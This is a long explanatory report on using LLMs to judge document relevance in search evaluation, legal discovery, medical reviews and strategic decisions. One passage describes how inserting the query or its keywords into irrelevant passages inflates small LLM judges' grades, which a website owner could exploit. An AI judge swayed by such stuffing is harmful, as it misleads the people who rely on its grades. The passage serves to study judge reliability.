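A search engine can improve its results by having an AI judge grade the first hundred or so and then sorting them by grade. When Clarke's team did this to the organisers' standard run at TREC 2024, the run rose from 9th to 4th place by human grades. Developers therefore have a good reason to build such judges into their engines, even if they don't want to manipulate a test.

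Clarke and Dietz simulated every team re-ranking its results with UMBRELA's grades. Human grades showed consistent improvement in the engines, but the ranking of engines based on human grades and the one based on UMBRELA's agreed less than before, especially near the top.

| Runs compared | Tau, runs as submitted | Tau, all runs re-ranked with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
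| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

The tau of −0.40 suggests that the AI's ranking of the top five runs was uninformative, rather than reliably backwards. Five runs make only ten pairs, of which seven were in opposite order, and a random ranking would do at least that badly 24% of the time. Most of the disagreement among the top 20 was already there before the re-ranking.

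The scores themselves are stronger evidence of circularity. Twelve of the re-ranked runs had a nearly perfect nDCG, above 0.95, by UMBRELA's grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human grades. A developer who relied on the AI's scores would think there was almost nothing left to improve.

Suppose an insurer's search tool uses an LLM to pick the documents for each water-damage claim, and the same LLM is used to test the tool. If the model wrongly classifies a plumber's note about corrosion as irrelevant, the tool leaves the note out and the test doesn't count the omission as an error. Testing with a different model would help only if that model didn't make the same mistake.

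### Can a judge measure something better than itself?

Soboroff (2024), who works at NIST and co-wrote the TREC 2024 study, makes a more general argument in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. He argues that judging documents and searching for them are the same problem, because both involve predicting which documents are relevant. A test treats the judge's predictions as the truth, so no search engine can score higher than one that agrees with the judge completely.

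Suppose ten documents are relevant to a topic, but the judge marks only eight of them as relevant. An engine that returns exactly those eight gets a perfect score, while a better engine that returns all ten appears to have made two mistakes. If an old LLM supplied the judgements, a newer, better LLM could therefore look worse than the old one.

In an extreme case published in 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues marked random documents from TREC pools as relevant and scored search engines against them, and the best engines ranked among the worst in this test. Other researchers later explained that the method tended to pick documents that many engines had found, so it rewarded engines for resembling the rest and penalised the best ones for finding documents that the others had missed.

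Soboroff acknowledges that the limit applies to human judges too. Assessors make mistakes, and a second assessor with the same need would score less than perfectly against the first. He accepts this limit for people because search engines are meant to extend what people can do, which makes human performance the ideal. His preference for human judges therefore depends on his view of what search engines are for, as well as on the mathematics of scoring.

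The limit also matters less while engines are well below it. The best run at TREC 2025 had an nDCG of 0.69 by human grades, and an imperfect judge can still rank engines of that quality if its mistakes don't favour particular ones. Soboroff asks why LLMs that are good enough to judge relevance shouldn't be used as the search engine. One reason is that an engine may have to search millions of documents in under a second, while a judge can spend much longer on a few thousand. Soboroff allows for a judge that has information the engines lack, such as human grades for some documents on the same topics. He also suggests using LLMs to look for mistakes in human judgements.

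### Generous grades and uninformative confidence

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at individual grades instead of rankings. They had four small open models grade passages from the 2019 and 2020 TREC tests from 0 to 3. The table gives the results for 2019. Confidence is the probability the model gave to the grade it chose.

| Model | Graded higher than people did | Graded lower | Confidence when rightly calling a passage relevant | Confidence when wrongly doing so |
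|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 62% | 8% | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50% | 12% | 90.2% | 88.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 10% | 93.9% | 93.2% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 47% | 10% | 97.7% | 97.6% |

The models seldom gave irrelevant passages the highest grade, but they often called them slightly or moderately relevant. They were nearly as confident when wrong as when right, so they had little of the metaknowledge that delegating by confidence requires. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the AI's scores using a small set of human grades, then has people judge only the documents on which the AI has low confidence. Relying on these models' raw confidence would miss most of their errors, but the adjustment might make the scores more informative.

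Another result from Yu, Li and colleagues suggests a better way to find doubtful cases. They showed the models two passages of different quality and asked which was more relevant, then asked again with the order reversed. The models contradicted themselves on 24% to 45% of pairs, usually with over 95% confidence both times. When they chose the same passage both times, they were right 85% to 93% of the time. An organisation could ask the AI about each pair in both orders and send the pairs with contradictory answers to a person.

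The models' grades also depended too much on wording. The researchers took passages that were irrelevant to a query (for example, whether goldfish grow) and inserted the query at the beginning. Gemma gave most of these passages the highest grade, while Mistral and Qwen did so far less often. Inserting a list of the query's words also tended to raise the grades. But when the researchers inserted a sentence that answered the question without using any of its words, the models rarely gave the top grade. A website owner could exploit this by adding likely search terms to a page, while a useful document might be graded too low because its author used different words.

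These models have only three to eight billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest LLMs, which may not all have the same problems. In an earlier test at Bing, an LLM was stricter than people (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023, *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences*). With one set of instructions, it called 44% of 3,000 documents irrelevant, compared with 33% for TREC assessors. The assessors agreed with 94% of its "relevant" judgments but only 68% of its "irrelevant" ones, so it rejected about a fifth of the documents they considered relevant. That could be acceptable to someone who wants a few good documents, but not to someone who needs every relevant one.

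### Do newer models judge better?

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, October 2026) tests whether newer versions of a model make better judges. It uses the same 2019 and 2020 TREC tests, with the instructions unchanged. The table gives the 2019 results with UMBRELA's instructions. The correlation shows how closely the AI's grades rise and fall with the human ones.

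| Older and newer model | Same grade as people | Correlation with human grades |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-5.4 mini | 56% → 35% | 0.61 → 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 nano → GPT-5.4 nano | 39% → 51% | 0.40 → 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.8 Flash | 43% → 47% | 0.58 → 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite → 3.5 Flash Lite | 45% → 54% | 0.59 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-9B | 58% → 36% | 0.54 → 0.54 |

Newer versions weren't consistently better, and two matched people's grades much less often. But the correlation between their grades and people's hardly changed, which suggests that they still ranked passages about as well but used different cutoffs between grades. As with poor calibration, rescaling may correct this.

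An average can also hide many changes in individual judgements. On 28% of passages across the two years, GPT-4o mini gave the same grade as people but GPT-5 mini did not. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, the figure was only 2.3%. An organisation that uses an AI judge should therefore check it against a sample of human grades whenever the model changes, especially after a major update.

The instructions also matter. In a second method, the AI answered a fixed list of questions about each passage instead of grading it directly. With this method, the share of matching grades was 48% for Qwen2.5-7B, 15% for Qwen3-8B and 56% for Qwen3.5-9B.

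Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab tested only the smaller and faster commercial models and open models of up to nine billion parameters, so their results don't show how well the strongest models of 2026 judge relevance. They also measured agreement on single passages, not on the ranking of search engines. Because they treated the human grades as correct, they could not tell whether a new model that agreed less with those grades was judging worse or was right where the assessors were wrong.

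A larger model gave mixed results on pictures. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, judged whether pictures and captions matched. Judging one set of 6,554 pairs cost about $6. An expert agreed with 83% of the matches o3 accepted in that set, but o3 missed about a third of the matches the expert accepted. The study concludes that o3 is close to an additional human judge but not interchangeable with one.

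### Is it a matter of accuracy or of whose need it is?

People might be the right judges of relevance because they are more accurate than AI, or because they are the ones who need the information. Only the first reason would weaken as AI improves.

If people set the standard for relevance because they judge it more accurately than AI, they should do so only as long as that remains true. Their advantage may already be small, since assessors work quickly and often disagree. A test that treats human grades as correct can never show that an AI is better than the people who gave them. Researchers would need to compare both against a more reliable standard, such as the careful judgment of several experts or of the person who made the search.

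If relevance depends on what the searcher needs, making an AI more accurate helps less. Soboroff points out that what a searcher finds relevant depends on everything she already knows, and changes as she reads. A claims handler who looks up her company's rules on slow leaks may find all she needs in the first result. The next nine match her query just as well, but they are no longer useful to her. Neither an AI nor another person can tell this from the query and the documents alone.

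But this argument supports giving authority to the person searching, not to people in general. A hired assessor who reads someone else's query has to guess what they wanted, just as an AI does. At TREC 2024, the queries came from Bing's records, not from the assessors' own needs. At TREC 2025, software combined related queries into longer topics, such as one about the effects of sport on society, so possibly nobody ever had that exact need. An assessor's guess about an imaginary searcher should probably outrank an AI's only if it is a better guess.

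Clarke and Dietz say that only people can provide a true standard of relevance, because an LLM isn't carrying out a task for which it needs the information. But the human assessors weren't either. Soboroff describes their work as deciding whether they would include a document in a report that they never write. Assessors have needed information themselves and have found documents useless, which may help them imagine what a searcher wants. That would be a reason to expect them to guess better than an LLM, which researchers can test.

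Thomas and colleagues at Bing used feedback from real searchers as the standard, and chose the LLM and instructions that best predicted it. An organisation can test hired assessors against the same feedback, then use either them or the LLM, depending on which predicts it better for the price. Circularity is still a danger, so the organisation would need to keep collecting feedback and withhold some of it from the people who build the search engine.

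The searcher's authority also has limits. She can say whether a page about lemons answered her question, but her answer doesn't make the page's claims about cancer true. A claims handler may dismiss a plumber's invoice as irrelevant when the insurance policy makes it decisive. Relevance in that case depends on the policy's wording, so a colleague or an AI that understands the policy better can show her that she is wrong. Relevance also depends on written criteria in much legal and medical document review.

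## How do lawyers and medical reviewers share the search for relevant documents with machines?

During the *discovery* stage of an American lawsuit, each side can request documents on stated subjects from the other, and whoever receives a request must search their own files. So one side defines relevance, its opponent interprets and applies the definition, and a judge settles disputes. A lawyer for the side that searched then signs the response. By signing, she certifies under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that she made a reasonable inquiry and that the response follows the rules.

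In medicine, a *systematic review* gathers every study on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes. The same people usually write down what counts as relevant, apply those criteria to thousands of abstracts and are responsible for the result.

Both professions now share the reading with machines, and both measure the outcome in the same way:

recall = relevant documents found / all relevant documents

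precision = relevant documents found / all documents selected

If recall is low, the search may miss the e-mail that would have decided the case, or the clinical trial that would have changed the advice to doctors. Low precision mostly wastes time, although a company that hands over too much may also reveal confidential papers.

### How technology-assisted review works

In *technology-assisted review* (TAR), software learns from lawyers' decisions which documents are likely to be relevant. The usual form today is continuous active learning, which Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, refined so that it needs very little to start. It works like this:

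1. A lawyer gives the software a short query, a description of the topic or one relevant document.
2. The software scores every document by how likely it is to be relevant.
3. People read the highest-scoring unread documents and mark each as relevant or not.
4. The software learns from their decisions and scores the rest again.
5. People and software repeat steps 3 and 4 until relevant documents become rare.
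6. People check a random sample of what is left.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues describe an older form that separates training from use. Lawyers mark a set of training documents, test the software on a separate set, and stop training once it is accurate enough. They then read only the documents that the software scores highly. In both forms, a person normally reads a document before the other side receives it, so the decision the lawyers delegate is which documents nobody will read.

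### Is it better than reading everything?

Lawyers were slow to trust TAR because they assumed that a careful person who reads every document will find nearly all the relevant ones. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, tested that assumption with data from a 2009 TREC exercise. The organisers wrote a mock lawsuit with requests for documents from 836,165 e-mails and attachments of the energy company Enron. Two teams, the search company H5 and the University of Waterloo, used software to help answer five of the requests. For comparison, law students and professional reviewers read a sample of about 7,000 documents per request. Grossman and Cormack used these samples to estimate how well the reviewers would have done on the whole collection. When a team disputed a reviewer's decision, a senior lawyer made the final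 decision.

| Subject of the request | Recall, TAR | Recall, people alone | Precision, TAR | Precision, people alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 78% | 76% | 91% | 5% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 67% | 80% | 88% | 27% |
| Financial forecasts | 87% | 25% | 69% | 13% |
| Destruction of documents | 76% | 37% | 84% | 26% |
| Football and gambling | 76% | 79% | 91% | 89% |
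| Average | 77% | 59% | 85% | 32% |

The teams read 1.9% of the collection on average. The difference in average precision is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in recall isn't statistically significant.

Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had rejected. They classed 65% of these decisions as plain mistakes, such as rejecting an e-mail whose author planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m. They attributed another 31% to misapplied guidelines and found only 4% debatable.

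The study's obvious weakness is that Grossman and Cormack chose two of eleven teams because they expected them to do well, and Cormack had led the Waterloo team himself. The study also didn't test the software alone, since someone at Waterloo read every document that the team handed over. It compared people who read everything with people who read where the software directed them, so it offers evidence that software can help reviewers but doesn't show that software beats them.

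Courts accepted TAR soon afterwards. In 2012 Judge Andrew Peck approved it in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, provided that lawyers designed a suitable process and checked its quality. In 2015 a federal court called it "black letter law" that a party may use TAR. Disputes since then have mostly been about how to check the results.

### Checking the discarded documents

Suppose lawyers have found 2,000 relevant documents and stop with 90,000 unread. One of them reads a random 1,500 of the 90,000 and finds nothing relevant. If a share p of the pile were relevant, the chance of that would be about

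(1 − p)^1500,

which falls to 5% when p is 0.2%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.2% of the pile, or 180 documents, is relevant. Recall is then at least 2,000/2,180, or about 92%.

The same sample of 1,500 with no relevant documents would be much less reassuring if the unread pile were larger. If 900,000 documents were unread, up to 1,800 could be relevant, and recall might be as low as 53%. If the sample had instead contained three relevant documents, her best estimate for the original pile would be 180 missed documents, but the upper limit would be about 465, and recall could be as low as 81%.

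Lawyers call this an *elusion test*. It covers only documents that nobody read, so it can't detect a relevant document that a person read and wrongly rejected. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of discovery specialists, gives an invented example with five million documents.

| Documents | Number | Relevant in a random sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
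| Read and accepted | 250,000 | 450 of 500 | 225,000 |
| Read and rejected | 750,000 | 200 of 500 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 80,000 |

An elusion test, which assumes that reviewers made no mistakes, gives a recall of 76% (250,000/330,000). Sampling all three groups gives 37% (225,000/605,000).

Real reviews can go wrong in the same way. In one review that the law firm Redgrave studied in 2026, the elusion test indicated 100% recall, but a sample of the whole collection indicated 64%. When a reviewer wrongly rejects a document, the software also learns to give similar documents low scores. In April 2025 the judge in a large American case about insulin prices rejected Express Scripts' plan to rely on an elusion test and ordered a sample from the full collection.

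A person should read the sample, because an AI that has discarded a document would probably reject it again. The same circularity distorts tests of search engines. Preferably, the reader should not know which group each document came from.

### What LLMs have changed

A lawyer using an LLM writes instructions instead of marking examples. She compares the model's answers on a test set with people's answers, rewrites the instructions where the two disagree too often, and then has the model label every document.

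Redgrave compared this method with active learning on 45,004 documents from the archive of the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. A document was relevant if it bore on whether the company had obeyed federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. An expert marked 1,000 randomly chosen documents without seeing either method's answers, and found 73 relevant.

| | LLM | Review team with active learning |
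|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Human hours | 18 | 1,123 |

*Results Are In*, published on the website of Relativity, which sells both tools, concludes that the LLM was faster and more complete. Its author, Keeling, also co-wrote the study. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalyses the data and rejects the comparison. The LLM's score included everything it selected, but the other tool's score included only documents that junior lawyers had also accepted, and they had rejected 34% of what the expert considered relevant. Applying the same rule to both tools removes the LLM's advantage in recall.

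| Who has the final say | Recall, LLM | Recall, active learning |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | 88% | 97% |
| Junior lawyers | 60% | 64% |

The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because active learning had by then selected about three quarters of the collection. An older kind of classifier, which Cormack and Grossman had developed themselves, did better against the LLM. It matched the LLM after training on junior lawyers' decisions about 2,000 documents, and took eight seconds to train and run on an ordinary computer once the documents had been indexed. But reading those 2,000 documents at the review team's pace would take about 50 to 65 hours, so the LLM still needed less human time.

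After the expert had finished, the researchers showed him the LLM's reasons for selecting 151 documents he had rejected, and he changed his mind on ten. Keeling considers this a benefit of having a second reader. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, replies that nobody can tell whether the LLM corrected the expert or merely persuaded him, since no second expert checked and he never reconsidered the documents he had accepted. If all ten were relevant, he had missed at least 12% of the relevant documents in the sample. So when tools' scores against a single expert differ only slightly, we can't tell which tool is better.

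In January 2026, the law firm Winston & Strawn wrote that no authority had declared it reasonable to use generative AI to decide which documents are relevant. That changed in July with *Schulte v. LinkedIn*. LinkedIn had Relativity's LLM make the final relevance decisions, while people checked samples from each category. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026), the former judge who approved technology-assisted review (TAR) in 2012, calls it the first federal decision to accept this.

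The ruling is narrow, because the plaintiffs never objected to the LLM itself. They wanted LinkedIn to run it on all the files, instead of first filtering them with 25 search phrases, and to disclose error rates. The judge refused, largely because of the cost and because the plaintiffs had shown no specific fault in the search. The order also sets no precedent, as the trade site ComplexDiscovery notes.

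The search phrases matter because an LLM can't find documents they have already filtered out. If the phrases catch 50% of the relevant documents and the LLM finds 70% of those, overall recall is 35%, not the 70% measured for the LLM alone.

Some parties now agree on checks in advance. The podcast Meet and Confer with Kelly Twigger describes an agreement with separate rules for LLM review. Under those rules, the parties report recall and precision and draw samples with a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. If that margin applies to the share of documents that are relevant, a sample needs about 2,400 documents. The margin for recall is wider because recall depends only on the relevant documents in the sample. Redgrave's expert found 73 relevant documents in a sample, so the interval around the LLM's 88% recall ran from 78% to 94%.

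The rules tie the effort a search requires to what is at stake, so Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work at Relativity, reject the common idea that 75% or 80% recall is always enough. LLMs may make a more thorough search affordable. In Robinson's *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey*, 23 respondents gave per-document prices for both LLM review and on-site review by lawyers, and 18 of them put LLM review in a lower price band.

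### Screening abstracts for medical reviews

A search for a systematic review can return thousands of abstracts, but perhaps only a few dozen describe studies that belong in the review. Traditionally, two people screen each abstract independently and then read the full text of those that pass. Software can rank the abstracts by active learning, as it does in lawsuits, or an LLM can apply the review's written criteria to every abstract.

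LLMs can now find the relevant studies for a systematic review very well. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2025) reports that its system found 97% of the relevant studies, while the usual process with two people found 82%. Both correctly rejected about 98% of the irrelevant ones.

At those rates, in a set of 10,000 abstracts with 100 relevant studies, the AI would miss three relevant studies and the people would miss 18. Reviewers could keep every abstract that either the AI or the people accept, but they would then have to read up to about 400 irrelevant papers in full. If the AI's errors were unrelated to the people's, this approach would miss fewer than one relevant study on average. In practice it would probably miss more, because a vague abstract can mislead both.

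Ranking saves work only if reviewers stop before reading everything. One of the simpler rules for when to stop is to wait for a fixed number of irrelevant abstracts in a row, such as 50. But if 1% of the abstracts at that point in the ranking were still relevant, the next 50 would all be irrelevant 61% of the time.

Under a stricter rule, reviewers first screen abstracts at random until they have found ten relevant studies, which they hide from the software. They then read in the software's ranked order until all ten have turned up. If the ranked reading had found only 74% of all relevant studies, the chance that it included all ten would be 0.74^10, or about 5%. The reviewers can therefore be about 95% confident that recall is at least 74%. However, if only 1% of abstracts are relevant, they have to screen about 1,000 at random to find the first ten.

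The lawyers' check on discarded documents works badly for medical reviews because they have so few relevant studies. Suppose reviewers have found 20 and left 5,000 abstracts unread. To claim a recall of at least 95%, they must rule out having missed two. If they read a random share f of the remaining abstracts, the chance of overlooking both is about (1 − f)². To bring that below 5%, they would have to read about 78% of the abstracts, or some 3,900. If an LLM screens every abstract, reviewers don't have to decide when to stop, but they still need evidence of how many relevant studies it rejects.

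### Who answers for a medical review?

The *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (2025) is joint guidance from four organisations that set standards for evidence reviews: Cochrane (which publishes reviews of health evidence), the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Under the guidance, reviewers are ultimately responsible for their review, including the decision to use AI. According to Cochrane, they must also ensure that AI doesn't compromise the rigour of their methods. The four organisations support a more detailed framework, RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), and want developers to publish enough about their tools for reviewers to judge whether to use them.

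Authors should also report any AI that "makes or suggests judgements", including software that only recommends rejecting an abstract. LinkedIn could keep its error rates from its opponents, who had no access to the files it had searched. Readers of a medical review can usually run the same database search, so if the authors report how they used AI, other researchers can screen the abstracts again and look for missing studies.

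## Should AI take part in strategic choices?

Working out which facts matter is a large part of a strategic choice, such as an insurer's decision whether to stop covering homes on flood plains. The insurer's directors therefore can't write down in advance what counts as relevant, as medical reviewers can before they read the first abstract. In experiments, AI has written business plans that investors liked and forecast events about as well as the best human forecasters, which suggests that it can help with such choices. There is much less evidence that it can tell which problems are worth working on, and forecasting can't determine what a company should aim for.

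### What makes a choice strategic

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) describes strategic decisions as high-stakes choices among long-term courses of action, in new and complex situations where feedback is late and noisy. *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) adds that such decisions are often irreversible. For example, an insurer that leaves the flood plains can't easily win back its customers there. It may take ten years to find out whether leaving was a mistake, and even then nobody will know what would have happened if the insurer had stayed.

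This makes it hard to work out who should decide. An insurer can measure an AI's error rate on a thousand claims, but it makes too few strategic choices to do the same for them. Showing reliably that someone who is right 60% of the time does better than a coin toss takes a record of nearly 200 decisions. A board that makes two strategic choices a year would need almost a century to reach that number. The evidence therefore comes from tasks that resemble strategy but are easier to repeat or score.

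### Writing and judging business plans

In their first study, Csaszar and colleagues randomly chose ten business plans from the complete English-language applications to a European start-up programme, five accepted and five rejected. They gave GPT-3.5, an early LLM, each entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the rest of the plan: the solution, the market and how to reach customers. They then asked 250 people with investment experience to judge ten plans each, without telling them that an AI had written some of the plans. Each evaluator saw only one version of each plan, either the entrepreneur's or the AI's.

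Evaluators would have accepted 57% of the entrepreneurs' versions into the programme. Their acceptance rate for the AI's versions would have been 5 percentage points higher. Nearly all of this difference came from the plans the programme had turned down.

| Advantage of the AI's version | Rejected plans | Accepted plans |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators who would accept it | +7 points | +3 points |
| Evaluators who wanted to meet the company | +8 points | −2 points |
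| Stated likelihood of investing (0 to 100) | +5.9 | −0.8 |

Better spelling doesn't explain the result, because the researchers used an LLM to correct the entrepreneurs' grammar. But the entrepreneurs had chosen the problems, and that choice is arguably the most strategic part of a business plan. The study also covers only ten problems. Nobody carried out the AI's plans, so the study shows that they appealed to investors, not that they would have worked.

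The second study compared how an LLM and investors judged 138 plans from a start-up competition. Three to five investors had scored each plan. The LLM scored each plan three times by the same criteria, and its average scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the investors' averages. The correlation was highest for finances (0.57) and lowest for how innovative the idea was (0.21).

Csaszar and colleagues also report that the AI agreed with the investors' average more closely (0.51, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement) than individual investors agreed with one another (0.25). That comparison flatters the AI, because averages are less noisy than single scores. If two investors agree at 0.25, a standard formula predicts that the averages of two separate panels of four would agree at

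(4 × 0.25) / (1 + 3 × 0.25) = 0.57.

The AI therefore predicted one panel's opinion about as well as a second panel would have. This is still impressive for a model that newer ones have long overtaken. But investors who agree with one another can all be wrong, and the study didn't check which companies succeeded.

Doshi and colleagues tested how consistent AI judgements are by having several LLMs rank business models, using different prompts and assigned roles, and comparing the rankings with those of human experts. One study used 60 AI-written business models, and the other used 60 from a competition. Single AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but the combined rankings tended to resemble the experts'. A director who asks a chatbot whether a plan is good might therefore get a different answer if she rephrased the question.

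### AI advice for business owners in Kenya

Business owners also have to act on the advice they take. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. About half, chosen at random, could ask a GPT-4-based assistant for business advice over WhatsApp. The researchers tracked the revenues and profits of all the businesses.

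The AI assistant had no clear effect on business performance on average. But businesses that had been doing well before the experiment did just over 15% better with the assistant, while those that had been doing badly did about 8% worse. If the two groups were of equal size, these effects would average out to a gain of 3% or 4%, so reporting only the average would have hidden both.

According to Otis and colleagues, the stronger and weaker entrepreneurs asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out. An owner who hears five reasonable suggestions has to know that her shop can afford only one, and that another would drive away her regular customers.

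This seems to conflict with the first business-plan study, where the AI improved on the weakest plans the most. The results may differ because the AI wrote those plans by itself and evaluators judged them on paper, whereas the weaker Kenyan entrepreneurs had to choose among the AI's suggestions and bear the consequences of the bad ones. Many of their decisions were probably also smaller and easier to reverse than leaving a market. A newer model might give advice that needs less sorting, but it would still have only the information the owner gives it about her shop.

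### Can prediction replace a theory?

*Theory Is All You Need* (Felin and Holweg, 2024) gives the best-known argument against leaving strategy to AI. Felin and Holweg consider AI largely backward-looking and imitative because it predicts what is likely from statistical patterns in existing data. A valuable new strategy, however, often rests on a belief that the existing data don't support, a mismatch they call *data–belief asymmetry*. Someone who holds such a belief has a theory of what causes what, which she can use to choose an experiment that produces new data.

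The main example is heavier-than-air flight. By 1900 most attempts had failed, and a forecaster who relied on that record would have given the next attempt poor odds. The Wright brothers thought the main unsolved problem was how to control an aircraft. They tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel they built, and flew in 1903.

An insurance director might believe that flood-plain homes would be profitable to insure if the company paid for flood doors and raised the electrical sockets. If no insurer has tried this, there are no claims data to confirm it. But she can use her theory to design a test in which the company fits out 200 homes, leaves 200 similar ones alone, and compares the damage after the next flood.

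Felin and Holweg support their view of the mind by comparing how people and machines learn language. They estimate that a child hears about 36.5 million words in its first five years, while the LLMs of early 2024 trained on some 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 350,000 times as many. They conclude that human learning isn't just a slower version of what an LLM does. That may well be true, but systems that learn differently can still end up with the same abilities, so experiments are needed to find out whether AI can produce and test new theories.

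A forecaster can also recommend a bold idea that has a low probability of success. Suppose an AI puts the chance that flood doors will work at 2%. If a trial costs €1 million and success would be worth €100 million, the trial has an expected return of €2 million, twice its cost, and is worth running. A company that considers payoffs as well as predictions can therefore back an idea that will probably fail, according to the data. Someone has to think of flood doors first, but an AI could do that. When Csaszar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to criticize a business school's plan for spending a billion-dollar gift, it produced 15 objections, including that a curriculum built around current technology would soon be out of date.

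The example of flight also has a selection problem. People remember the Wright brothers because their theory worked, and have forgotten most of the inventors whose equally bold theories were wrong. A manager's confidence in her own theory is weak evidence for it, so better predictions would help her decide which of her contrarian ideas to fund.

Felin and Holweg's objection is stronger when it concerns competition. Csaszar and colleagues accept that ideas from AI systems like those of 2024 would probably cluster in areas that their training data cover well. Suppose five insurers ask the same model where to expand, and all enter the same market, worth €10 million a year. Each gets about €2 million, less than it would have got by entering a €5 million market alone. Even the best recommendation for a single company can be a poor one if its competitors follow it too, so a company has reason to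 value a director who sees opportunities that her rivals' software doesn't identify.

### How well does AI forecast?

AI has improved at prediction very quickly. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026).

Metaculus also runs a separate comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

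100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it).

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average scores per question relative to the professionals. A score of 0 means that the two did equally well. If an event happens after the professionals gave it an 80% chance and the bots gave it 70%, the bots score −13.4.

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
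|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.94). Professionals still took the top four places in a ranking of individuals, ahead of every bot.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by people with excellent records, disputes the wider conclusion in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the tournament questions are all short-term, and reports that LLMs haven't matched its forecasters in work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It also says Metaculus's professionals lead by a large margin, which was true in 2025 but not in 2026. The objection about short-term questions is a good one, because a strategy may take a decade to succeed or fail.

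Strategy also depends on conditional forecasts, such as what would happen to profits if the directors left the flood plains. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought that AI was still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

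Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose insurers usually leave flood plains after a severe flood, and insurance prices also rise after a severe flood. A forecaster could then rightly predict higher profits for insurers that leave, although leaving didn't cause the higher profits. To separate cause from correlation, one can ask for forecasts under every combination of the other factors that might matter. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but little work for an AI. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but knows of no study of how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test AI on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

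People and AI can both miss sudden change. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. AI solved one in September. A single surprise at 5% proves little, but he says forecasters have underestimated AI every year. A strategy that depends on how fast a new technology improves may therefore need more room for error than the forecasts suggest.

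### Choosing experiments

Felin and Holweg attach most importance to the ability to design experiments and learn from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability in AI research. It divides "research taste" into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and measures the last two.

In each of eight tasks, a *researcher*, either an AI model or a human expert, worked on a fixed problem, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The researcher described an experiment, a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran it, and the researcher used the results to plan the next experiment. This kept programming skill out of the comparison. Every attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The study recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the AI models with the best human attempt.

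Experts and models are compared by how much computing time each needs to reach the same score. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has risen more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

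The models chose experiments and used the results to choose better ones, which is strong evidence that AI can do more than imitate old data. When given more time to think, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, often wrote down the result it expected and the conditions under which it would stop before running an experiment.

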